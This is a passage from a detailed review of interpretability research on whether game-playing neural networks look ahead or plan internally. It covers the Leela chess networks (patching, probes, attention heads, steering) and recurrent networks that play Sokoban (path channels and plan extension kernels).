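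As with the newline in Qwen3 32B, a probe can find information at a position where patching has little effect. In chess, though, patching might miss a representation of the opponent's best reply that the network does use. Jenner and colleagues measure the effect as a fall in the odds of the player's move, and they point out that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make that move look any worse. They also suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter much.

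### Two good lines

Following one line of moves is different from search, which compares several. In a post about the paper, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner (2024) gives an example of look-ahead without real search, in which a network examines one promising line and falls back on a safe move if the line fails.

The team briefly tried a few puzzles in which either of two first moves led to checkmate. Interfering with one move left Leela's estimate of its winning chances high, but interfering with both made the estimate drop. This suggests the network treats either route as enough to win. Jenner told Filan that the team never turned this into a systematic experiment because suitable puzzles were hard to find automatically.

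Cruz selected 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles. Each had two three-move lines, only one of which was actually best. Neither line could be a quick checkmate, since those seem to engage special mechanisms. Leela had to give each of the two first moves a probability of at least 30% and be fairly confident about how each line would continue. The first and third moves of the two lines also had to land on four different squares, so that Cruz could patch each separately.

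With the two lines labeled A and B, patching the target square of B's first move made Leela more likely to choose A, and patching A's made it more likely to choose B. This would happen in almost any network, because the probabilities of all moves add up to 1. But patching the target square of B's third move also often made Leela more likely to choose A, even though that square plays no direct part in scoring either first move. Leela therefore seems to use information about a future move in each line.

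That doesn't require Leela to compare the lines in any elaborate way. It could score each first move separately, using that line's own follow-up, and the final conversion into probabilities would then weigh the scores against each other. L12H12 appears to handle the two lines independently, which fits this account. The effects were also smaller than in puzzles with one line, and the four groups for which Cruz shows patching results contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each. The results are reasonable evidence that Leela looks ahead along more than one line, but weaker evidence of search.

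### Look-ahead or pattern recognition

A commenter on Jenner's post argued that Leela may simply recognise patterns that span several moves. It could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when Black's king is on h8, another white piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn the exceptions, such as when a black knight on g2 guards h4 or a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check.

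Such a network would also need information about h4, so patching that square would ruin its choice just as it ruins Leela's. The commenter concluded that these methods can't distinguish pattern recognition from look-ahead even in principle. On this view, the important question is whether the network can handle combinations it has never seen, because a general procedure for playing out moves could find a new kind of checkmate that a store of patterns could not.

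Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between the two. A network might learn the knight sacrifice only for those exact squares, or also for its mirror image, any capture on g6, or checkmates by other pieces. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle. It probably has no fully general procedure, but the same attention heads help it consider future moves in a wide range of positions.

The commenter then proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether a position leads to forced checkmate, while removing one tactical theme from the checkmate examples only. If the network looked ahead, it should still recognise checkmates with that theme by following its own predicted moves. Jenner expected a narrow theme to carry over anyway. He was less sure about a broad theme, but thought it might too if the two predictions shared most of the network. He and the commenter didn't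 agree on what the outcome would show.

The commenter later ran a different test on Leela, using 1,895 composed chess problems with a single winning move. Leela chose the right first move in just over half. In the checkmate problems it solved, its estimated chance of winning averaged only about 40%, although a player who had seen the checkmate would be almost certain of winning. The average was about 30% in the checkmate problems it missed. Leela also solved the longer checkmate problems more often than the shorter ones. Jenner answered that the problems may be so hard that Leela often finds the first move without understanding why it works, which the filter in the original study was meant to prevent. He agreed that look-ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength. The commenter accepted that the results are compatible with Leela relying mostly on pattern recognition, with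 some look-ahead.

Cruz's results are mixed evidence for a general look-ahead mechanism in Leela. If the attention head L12H12 does the same job for different numbers of moves ahead, it is more general than a memorised trick. But its dependence on particular arrangements of squares, and on checkmate, suggests a collection of specialised mechanisms.

Cruz wanted 112 puzzles in which Leela's top two moves both lead to checkmate, but found none in the Lichess collection, so he composed a few himself. Leela sometimes missed both checkmates even in simple ones, as one would expect from a network that relies on patterns common in its training. In one of these failures, however, L12H12 still attended weakly to the squares of the checkmates that Leela didn't choose.

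Cruz writes that he can't determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Jenner's narrower claim, that information about specific future moves affects the current move, doesn't depend on which it is. But apart from a few special cases, both researchers studied only puzzles that Leela solves, and neither tested another Leela network.

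## Chess: puzzles the network gets wrong, and a second Leela network

Jenner and colleagues and Cruz worked almost entirely with puzzles that Leela solves, so their results don't show whether look-ahead is missing when Leela fails. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles where the right move ranks first in an earlier layer of the network but not in the final output. They found that look-ahead was usually still present in these puzzles.

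The three researchers, at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Germany, used the same network as the original team and built on that team's public code. They posted the first version of their paper in August 2025 as *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* and have since revised it.

### Reading a move from each layer

Leela's policy head, which scores moves, normally receives only the last layer's vectors. To see which move scores highest at an earlier layer, Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens, which passes that layer's vectors to the policy head without the later layers' contributions. Leela rescales its vectors after every attention and MLP layer, so skipping the later layers entirely would give the policy head vectors in the wrong form. The researchers therefore set the outputs of the later attention and MLP layers to zero but kept the rescaling. This method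 involves no training, whereas a tool trained to imitate the final output would tend to hide the disagreements they were looking for.

The moves read from each layer are good enough to play games with. In a tournament between versions of Leela cut off at different depths, the version with no transformer layers had a rating of 351. The middle layers reached about 1,000, layer 13 (the second to last, counting from 0) reached 1,670, and the full network reached 2,268.

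In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen. The capture has a probability of 88% at layer 12, 31% at layer 13 and 6% in the output. The move with the highest output probability, 37%, is a losing queen retreat to c8.

Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using nearly the same filters as the original study, they found 8,648 of them on Lichess, along with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves. Leela misses the first move of a forgotten puzzle, but the researchers also required it to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves were on the board.

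An earlier layer can rank the right move first without look-ahead. The capture on f1 was already the top move in layer 0, at 46%, probably because early layers tend to favour captures. The researchers needed the original tests to find out whether look-ahead contributed.

### The three tests on forgotten puzzles

For activation patching, the original study used board changes that pushed the correct move's probability below 10%. In forgotten puzzles that probability is often low to begin with, so Sandmann and colleagues instead required the move's log odds to fall by at least 1. They also excluded puzzles where the squares they wanted to compare coincided, which left 5,597 forgotten and 12,080 solved puzzles.

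Both sets showed the same pattern. Patching the third move's target square had an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers. The effect faded after layer 11, by which point the information had moved to the first move's target square. In 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles, patching the third move's square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares.

For the attention test, the researchers removed the single weight in head L12H12 that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. This lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles, as it had in the original study's solved puzzles. In 61.6% of cases, that weight mattered more than the head's other 4,095 weights combined. In the f1 puzzle, removing it cut the probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. Of four other heads that Cruz had linked to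 look-ahead, two behaved similarly and two had no visible effect on forgotten puzzles.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy for the third move | 79% | 90% |
| Right move's median probability at layer 13 | 26% | 47% |
| Right move's median probability in the output | 16% | 80% |
| Right move on top at layer 13 | 44% | 77% |
| Average estimated chance of winning, before the first move | 22% | 63% |
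| Average estimated chance of winning, after the right first move | 76% | 89% |

The 90% for solved puzzles is close to the 92% that Jenner and colleagues reported. For forgotten puzzles, the researchers had to give the probe the target square of the correct first move, since Leela doesn't choose that move. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on these puzzles, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves.

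The causal effects were somewhat smaller in forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to the right move's lower starting probability, which leaves its log odds less room to fall. That is plausible, but a lower starting probability doesn't necessarily make the effect smaller. If a patch lowers a move's score by a fixed amount and leaves the other moves' scores unchanged, the log odds fall by that amount whatever the starting probability. A weaker look-ahead signal would also produce smaller effects, so the tests show that look-ahead is present in most forgotten puzzles, but not that it is as strong as usual.

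They also don't show that look-ahead found the solution in every case. The researchers tested 2,068 forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. Removing the key weight in L12H12 displaced the right move in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they removed all the head's other weights instead. Also removing the matching weight in a second head raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds, because the information can also travel by other routes.

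Leela's low estimates of its winning chances in these puzzles are compatible with the idea that it looks ahead and solves them internally, but they provide no evidence for it. In the f1 puzzle, the estimate is 1.4% before the winning capture and 99.8% after it. Sandmann and colleagues explain that Leela learns to predict how a game will end given the moves it is likely to play, so a low estimate is correct when it is likely to miss the win. They checked this by averaging its estimates after every legal move, weighted by the probability of each move. For forgotten puzzles, the average was 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%.

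### A preference for safe moves

The solutions to forgotten puzzles tend to be risky, and 87.3% involve a sacrifice. In 68.3% of these puzzles, Leela plays a quiet move instead. In 63.4%, the solution was still the top-ranked move after the last attention layer, so the final MLP layer must have displaced it.

To test whether Leela's later layers favour safe play, the researchers used Stockfish 8, an older chess program that scores positions with handwritten terms such as king safety and threats. For each layer and each term c, they calculated

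preference for c = sum over legal moves m of p(m) × (c after m − c before m)

where p(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. They put less weight on attacking.

The researchers then steered Leela against this preference. For each term, they used positions from ordinary games rather than puzzles to calculate the activation direction that would most increase the network's final preference for that term. They added a multiple of that direction to the vectors of all 64 squares at one layer. The best setting reduced the weight on limiting the opponent's threats, using a vector at layer 13 that was half as long as the average activation there. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the setting.

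This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the failures, but the 71.7% overstates how many solutions Leela had found and then rejected. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela with the same steering also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. The steering seems to work partly by pushing Leela towards forcing moves, which are usually right in puzzles. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice.

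Sandmann and colleagues considered this objection and found that the Stockfish terms more closely tied to such moves did tend to steer better. But three of the four safety-related terms steered better than that link would predict, and random directions helped much less.

Steering early in the network, at layer 2, gives clearer evidence of an override. It recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the general set. The right move's probability barely changed in the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in its log odds came in the last layer. So steering seems mainly to have stopped the last layer from rejecting the move, rather than helped Leela find it. How the network implements the preference remains unknown.

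On the forgotten puzzles, the search that Leela learns to imitate put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move, so Leela's training objective doesn't seem to cause these mistakes. The preference probably works well in ordinary games and carries over to positions where it is wrong.

Removing the last layer would not help either, because taking the move from layer 13 would recover about 3,800 forgotten puzzles but lose about 5,500 that Leela now solves. On the general set, steering gained 519 puzzles and lost 129.

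### What the failures add

Sandmann and colleagues extend the original finding by reporting that information about later moves can raise the odds of the right move without determining which move Leela plays. A wrong move is therefore only weak evidence that Leela did not look ahead. One of the positions Cruz composed had already suggested this.

Sandmann and colleagues also re-ran the original experiments on solved puzzles. Jenner and colleagues had fine-tuned the network to ignore earlier positions in the game, whereas Sandmann and colleagues used it as released, with the full game history. The main results held, so the fine-tuning didn't create the look-ahead result. However, as in Cruz's study, some of the code is shared with the original experiments.

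They also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different sizes and training generations, but ran the look-ahead tests on only one network.

### Sparse features in BT4

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a second Leela network, BT4. Like the first, it has 15 layers and one token per square, but its vectors have 1,024 numbers rather than 768, and each layer has 32 attention heads rather than 24. Without search, BT4 solves 97.0% of mate-in-two puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles.

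The team trained a transcoder for each MLP layer and a similar replacement, called a Lorsa, for each attention layer. A Lorsa feature is like a tiny attention head that carries a single number. Its activation on square i is

z_i = sum over squares j of A_ij × (w · h_j)

where A_ij is how much square i attends to square j, h_j is the vector at square j, and w is the direction the feature reads. Each term in the sum shows how much one square contributed, so researchers can see what information moved and where it came from. Each layer has 16,384 features of each kind, 30 of which are active on any square. The replacements are imperfect, especially for attention in the middle layers.

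To find which features support a particular move, Lin and colleagues remove one active feature at a time from BT4's residual stream and measure how the move's probability changes. They keep the most influential features, then remove each of these to see which later features change. They call the resulting graph a reasoning pathway. Its links are effects measured in BT4 itself, whereas the links in an attribution graph are calculated from a partly frozen replacement model.

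### The checkmate on h7

In the main example, White can give checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen (Qxh7+). BT4 assigns this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for another queen capture.

The checkmate depends on the white bishop on d3, which protects the queen on h7. The team found three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that carry this information from d3 to h7. Blocking that route in all three features lowered the probability of Qxh7+ to 23.4%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%, though an intervention that strong does more than remove the information.

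It also matters that Black's rook doesn't defend h7. A feature for squares the rook defends was active on g7 but not on h7. When the team copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, the probability of Qxh7+ fell to 9.3%. This is a good test because the change has a clear meaning in chess and the probability moved as expected.

The team's explanation for why BT4 underrates Qxh7+ is less convincing. Removing White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, raised the move's probability to 91.7%. Removing the feature that detects the pawn had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes White's position seem secure, which favours a more cautious move. But when they changed the features that supposedly carry this effect, the probabilities shifted by only two to four percentage points. The move BT4 favours instead is also a capture that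 gives check, so it isn't obviously cautious.

This example can't test look-ahead, because the game ends with the queen's move and there is no later move to represent.

### Separate pathways for candidate moves

Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways for BT4's two most likely moves across many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both moves. The average overlap was 7.1%, compared with 0.17% for randomly chosen features. It was 1.6% when one move was much more likely than the other and 13.7% when both moves started from the same square.

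Features also affected each other much more within a pathway than between pathways. In positions where BT4 was confident, removing a feature had an average effect of 67.1% on later features in the same pathway and 1.8% on those in the other pathway.

The team concludes that BT4 evaluates candidate moves in parallel, which fits Cruz's results on positions with two good lines. However, some separation between moves is expected because Leela networks calculate each move's score from the two squares it connects. The result also covers only the alternatives for the current move, not how far ahead BT4 follows each one.

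The study comes closest to testing look-ahead in a single mate-in-two puzzle, which has the same knight sacrifice on g6 and rook checkmate on h4 as Jenner and colleagues' main example. In the pathway for the knight move, rook-attack features are active on h4, and an attention feature in layer 14 carries information from that square to g6. Lin and colleagues say this corroborates the original finding.

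The example is encouraging but doesn't count as a reproduction. The team chose the pathway's features by their effect on the knight move, so those features probably matter to it. But the team reports no separate intervention on the h4 features, no comparison with other squares and no results across a set of puzzles. The features might also represent what the rook can attack now, rather than a checkmate one move later. Running the original patching test on BT4 would be a much better check, and it should need little adaptation because BT4 also uses one token per square.

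### Chess networks outside the Leela family

There appear to be no published look-ahead tests on chess networks outside the Leela family. The closest work is on Maia-3, a set of models that predict which move a human player of a given rating would make. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained them on human Lichess games in *Chessformer*. The largest model predicts 57.1% of moves correctly. Maia-3 also uses one token per square, so the tests could transfer to it quite easily.

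Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each attention head of an eight-layer Maia-3 model in turn, with the model set to imitate players rated from 700 to 2,500. At higher ratings, the heads that mattered most were deeper in the network. For knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers.

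Litman also found that this shift didn't depend on how many steps a puzzle requires the player to look ahead. Compared with other moves in the same positions, the extra shift was 0.15 layers for mate in one, 0.10 for mate in two and 0.12 for mate in three, with overlapping margins of error. The experiment measures where heads affect the current move, not whether the model represents later ones, so this result isn't evidence against look-ahead.

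In a demonstration of his open-source software for Maia-3, Litman reports that removing one head lowers the score of knight forks by 2.78, while no other head in that layer lowers it by more than 0.14. A fork wins material a move later, but the double attack is already on the board after the first move, so a head can detect it without looking further ahead.

Sandmann and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a conflict between look-ahead and learned preferences might also arise in a DeepMind network trained on Stockfish's evaluations to play without search. According to Monroe and colleagues, that network uses 77 tokens, 64 of which represent squares, so patching individual squares should be possible there too. With Maia-3, researchers could raise the rating and check whether patching the third move's square has a larger effect.

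## Sokoban: a retrained network and its planning mechanism

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in most of this research have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. There is no opponent and nothing is random, so a player could work out the whole solution before moving.

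Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind developed DRC, a network that plays Sokoban well. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), they suspected that it plans because it handled more boxes than it had trained on, learned from relatively few levels, and solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels when given extra time before its first move. Other researchers have since looked inside DRC networks and found what appears to be a map of their upcoming moves.

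### How a DRC network computes a move

The DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) network learns from rewards alone and has no built-in search procedure or simulator of the game. Its layers store a list of numbers for every square of the board. A channel consists of the numbers at one position in that list, across all the squares.

A layer updates each square by combining the values at that square and its neighbours, using the same small grid of weights, called a convolution kernel, everywhere on the board. The kernel usually covers 3 by 3 squares, so a layer passes most information only one square at a time, although the network also has a shortcut that summarises the whole board.

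The standard version, DRC(3,3), has three layers with 32 channels each. It runs all three layers three times before every move, and each run is called a tick. The network also keeps its stored values between moves, so unlike Leela it can carry a plan forward and improve it.

### Reading a route from the squares

For *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3), which solved 97.3% of unseen levels. For each square, they used probes to predict the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never.

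Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a given square, yet it did far better than a probe that read the board. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares barely helped. The network therefore seems to store its plan for each square in that square's numbers.

The researchers also used probes to try to read the player's next ten actions, in order, from all of a layer's values. These probes were only slightly better than probes that read the board, so the network seems to represent its plan more as a map of routes than as a sequence of actions.

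When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, with a few mistakes. Over successive ticks, paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several often grew at once. Here "forwards" and "backwards" mean directions along a route on the board, unlike in forward and backward planning in couplets.

Some planned routes changed over time. In one level, the first route pushed a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the player's way to another box. A few ticks later, the map showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network found a way round it, but when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network only sometimes used it.

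These are selected examples from levels designed to make the plans easy to see, so the systematic tests are better evidence. In each of 1,000 levels, the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and the map became a steadily more accurate prediction of what the player later did.

They also built levels where pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target blocks a corridor with another box at the far end. With corridors 2 squares long, the network solved at least half of the levels without extra time. With corridors 14 squares long, it had to stand still for three extra moves to solve at least half. One would expect this if the plan has to spread along the corridor before it can affect the first push.

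### Sending the player the long way round

Bush and colleagues tested whether the network uses the map by adding a probe's vector for a particular answer to the stored values at a square. The test levels had a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success only if the player then solved the level by the long route. They used one set of 200 levels to test the player's route and another to test a box's route, each made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

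| Layer changed | Player's route: probe vectors | Player's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results from the random vectors varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some of the vectors must have worked quite well. The gap for boxes in the first layer is therefore not very impressive, but the results for the player's route and for boxes in the third layer are strong. The researchers marked only the first square of the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest.

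A further experiment improved the network's play. Without extra time, the network failed all 200 levels in a new set of corridor puzzles. Marking a single square to show the player stepping into the corridor let it solve many of them without that time. This worked very well in the second layer. Marking the box's direction did no better than random vectors in the second layer, but was effective in the third. Random disruption would seldom turn a losing plan into a winning one, so this is good evidence that the network uses the map. Jenner's team had no comparable result for Leela.

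### The network that FAR.AI retrained

Researchers at FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, retrained the DRC(3,3) architecture on 2 billion moves and released the network with their code. In an earlier attempt by another group to reproduce the 2019 results, the network had learned more slowly and reached a lower peak. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues report that their DRC(3,3) learned about as well as the original, but that a smaller version, DRC(1,1), did not. The 2019 paper also gave different parameter counts, and its authors confirmed privately that some were typing errors.

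The two lines of work overlap, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI is an author of both papers. The FAR.AI paper first appeared in July 2024. The paper by Bush and colleagues followed in April 2025 and cites it for the finding that extra time improves play. A later revision of the FAR.AI paper calls the two projects concurrent and acknowledges adapting the square-by-square probes and some of their targets from Bush and colleagues.

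The two teams therefore aren't fully independent. But they trained separate networks with different inputs, one a code for the contents of each square and the other coloured pixels. Similar maps in both networks are better evidence than a re-run on one network would be.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their probes on hard levels from a standard collection. The probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100, and the probe for the player's direction scored 72.3. F1 penalises both missed moves and false alarms. The box-direction probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

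For their interventions, they changed the stored values h only as much as necessary to raise a probe's output to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

Here p is the probe's vector for the desired direction. The researchers also set the outputs for the other directions to zero. Changing the box direction had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases, but changing the player's direction did so in only 7.1%. The network tended to resist pushes that would trap a box. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figures rose to 82.5% for the box and 20.7% for the player.

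The 7.1% is far below Bush and colleagues' success rates of over 90% for the player's route, but the two experiments intervened differently. Bush and colleagues marked whole stretches of the board, in levels designed around a choice between two paths. The FAR.AI team changed only the square where the player stood, often when the next move was to push a box. The network seems to work out the player's moves largely from its plan for the boxes, so changing the player's direction would have little effect while that plan stays the same.

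### Walking in circles to gain time

The retrained network sometimes moves in a circle, returning to where it started without touching a box. Each move carries a 0.1-point penalty, but finishing a level earns 10 points, so a few extra moves are worthwhile if they prevent a push that makes the level unsolvable.

Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such cycles in medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five moves. Giving the network six moves' worth of extra computation at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When they replaced a cycle with standing still for the same number of moves, the player then followed the same path for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels.

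The map also improved about 60% faster per move during cycles than at comparable times in other levels. This evidence is weaker because the plans were worse when the cycles began, so they had more room to improve.

The most convincing test was to retrain the network with an option to wait. When waiting was penalized less than moving, the network waited more often, but the total number of steps it spent waiting or going in circles stayed about the same. So most of the circling seems to serve as thinking time, though some may be accidental.

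The extra time mainly helps the network avoid greedy mistakes. In levels that it solved only with six extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early when it didn't have those steps.

### Larger levels

The network's convolutional layers can process a board of any size, but the part that chooses the next move works only on boards of the original size, 10 by 10 including the outer walls. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced that part with simple probes that read the next move from each square, and combined the probes' outputs. They didn't retrain the layers that hold the plan.

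| Size of board | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| Both sides longer than 10 squares | 64 of 484 |
| One side longer than 10 squares | 38 of 203 |
| No larger than in training | 221 of 486 |

The largest levels the network solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels. The plan representation therefore works on larger boards, but the network solved only 13% of levels that were both wider and taller than those in training. It also failed more than half of the levels that were no larger than those it had trained on, so size isn't the only difficulty. Many levels in these collections are hard for people too.

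The network solved every version of a simple zig-zag course up to 15 by 15 squares, but none that were 16 by 16 or larger, however much extra time it had.

### Channels that represent directions

In June 2025, the FAR.AI group published *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a more detailed study of the same network. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many have a simple meaning. A "box right" channel, for example, is active on the squares from which the player will push a box to the right. The plan can therefore be read from the channels without training a probe.

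The researchers call 59 of the channels path channels. Of these, 20 represent the directions of boxes, 10 represent the player's directions, and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 include channels for the next move and for the positions of targets and boxes, and 21 that they couldn't interpret.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves 10 to 50. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over, then passes it to a short-term channel.

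To check the labels, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, so the network had to recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Doing this to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

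They also changed the channels directly to make the player take a different action. By a lenient standard that counts any alternative action as a success, this worked in 86.3% of cases for the box channels and 53.2% for the player's channels. Interventions using the earlier probes had worked in 82.5% and 20.7% of cases by the same standard. The improvement is within the margin of error for boxes but large for the player. The researchers think the probes had partly relied on channels that were correlated with the plan but didn't affect it.

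### How a kernel extends a path

Consider a single row of squares, and let R(x) be the activation of a "box right" channel at square x. Leaving out the network's other channels and nonlinear steps, the update is roughly

new R(x) = a × R(x − 1) + b × R(x + 1) + input from the board

Both a and b are positive. The first term extends the path forwards, because pushing a box right from x − 1 brings it to x, where the player could push it right again. The second term extends the path backwards, because if the plan includes a push from x + 1, the box has to reach that square first, and pushing it right from x would do that.

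Other kernels add corners by linking channels for different directions. For instance, if a box will move down onto a square, they make a push to the right from that square more likely. These weights are smaller, so paths tend to run straight and turn mainly when they can't continue. Walls and targets add negative values that stop a path from growing. The kernels encode part of the rules of Sokoban, although training never required the network to predict the next board.

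Taufeeque and colleagues show this in a small level with one box and one target, which is below and to the right of the box. The player can push the box down and then right, or right and then down, and the two routes are equally good.

1. At the start, kernels that read the board activate path channels around the box and the target. "Down" and "right" are about equally active on the box's square.
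2. Over the next few ticks, the straight kernels lengthen both routes from each end and the turning kernels add the corners.
3. The short-term channels for different directions suppress each other wherever they are active on the same square. "Down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right" does, so it wins on the box's square by the end of the second move.
4. The route that begins with "right" fades, and the player follows the other one.

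When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. The suppression therefore does choose between them.

### Dead ends and the question of search

The same kernels can undo a bad path. In a 20-by-20 level, a path growing backwards from the target took a wrong branch and ran into a wall. The wall produced a negative value, which the kernels passed back along the branch until another route replaced it. When the researchers made the value at the wall positive, the network kept the bad path and tried to go through the wall.

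They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at points where a planned square had suddenly faded next to a negative one. It kept the square active in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers think the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also have other uses, such as suppressing competing directions.

Whether this counts as search is less clear. In their 2024 paper, the FAR.AI group defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. They found no sign that the network compared the values of plans, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search in this sense. In their 2025 paper, they described a form of two-way search with backtracking, and suggested that the path activations act somewhat like values.

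In one experiment, the researchers gave the network two partly completed routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares missing. It chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network normally prefers short routes because they tend to connect first, and nothing in the path channels appears to measure a route's total length.

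Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. That is a strong label for a mechanism they have only partly explained. They can't yet say how the network decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan. In one level from the 2024 study, the player tries endlessly to put two boxes on the same target.

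The mechanism explains why the network fails on large boards. Activations weaken as a path gets longer, and the network had learned weights just strong enough for small levels. Multiplying the weights that update its stored values by 1.2 let it solve zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares. The researchers also report that it solved a level of 40 by 40 squares, but they give the factor as 1.4 in the main text and 1.2 in an appendix, where they also show the network stuck in a loop at 1.4.

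### Other networks and other games

The 2025 mechanism also appears in other training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC(3,3) networks and found path channels and extension kernels in all four, and mutual suppression between directions in most. They used an automatic labelling method that had recovered the first network's hand-labelled box and player channels with an F1 score of 73.7%.

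Both teams also looked for plans in other architectures. In names like DRC(1,9), the first number is the layer count and the second is the number of ticks per move. A ResNet is an ordinary convolutional network with no memory between moves.

| Network | Study | What the probes found | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | A plan, but less accurate far ahead | None reported |
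| DRC(1,9) | Bush and colleagues | A plan that improves with extra time | Very successful for the player's route, less so for boxes |
| DRC(9,1) | Bush and colleagues | A plan, mainly in layers 6 to 9 | Successful in some layers |
| ResNet, 24 blocks | Bush and colleagues | A plan that develops across the layers | Most successful in the first layer |
| ResNet, 9 blocks | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | 80% of box moves predicted 50 steps ahead | None reported |

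DRC(1,1) also walked in circles, and extra time removed about 60% of its early cycles. The ResNets can't use extra time, because they compute the plan from scratch at every move. Bush and colleagues had to make the probe vectors four times as long for the interventions on DRC(9,1) and the larger ResNet.

In the larger ResNet, interventions worked best in the first layer, even though the probes were more accurate in later layers. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms a rough plan early, when it is easiest to change, and then refines it. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

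There is even less evidence from other games. Bush and colleagues probed a DRC network that plays Mini PacMan, where the player collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it. They interpret their preliminary results as evidence of planning, but the results come only from probes. Guez and colleagues had earlier achieved good scores with DRC networks in several other games, including some Atari 2600 games, but they studied only the networks' behaviour.

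Plans of this kind may be unusually easy to find in Sokoban. A DRC network has a set of stored values for every square, so it can represent a route square by square. The boxes and targets are also obvious points from which to start planning a route at either end. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that a transformer, or a network trained on a different game, might learn a quite different algorithm.
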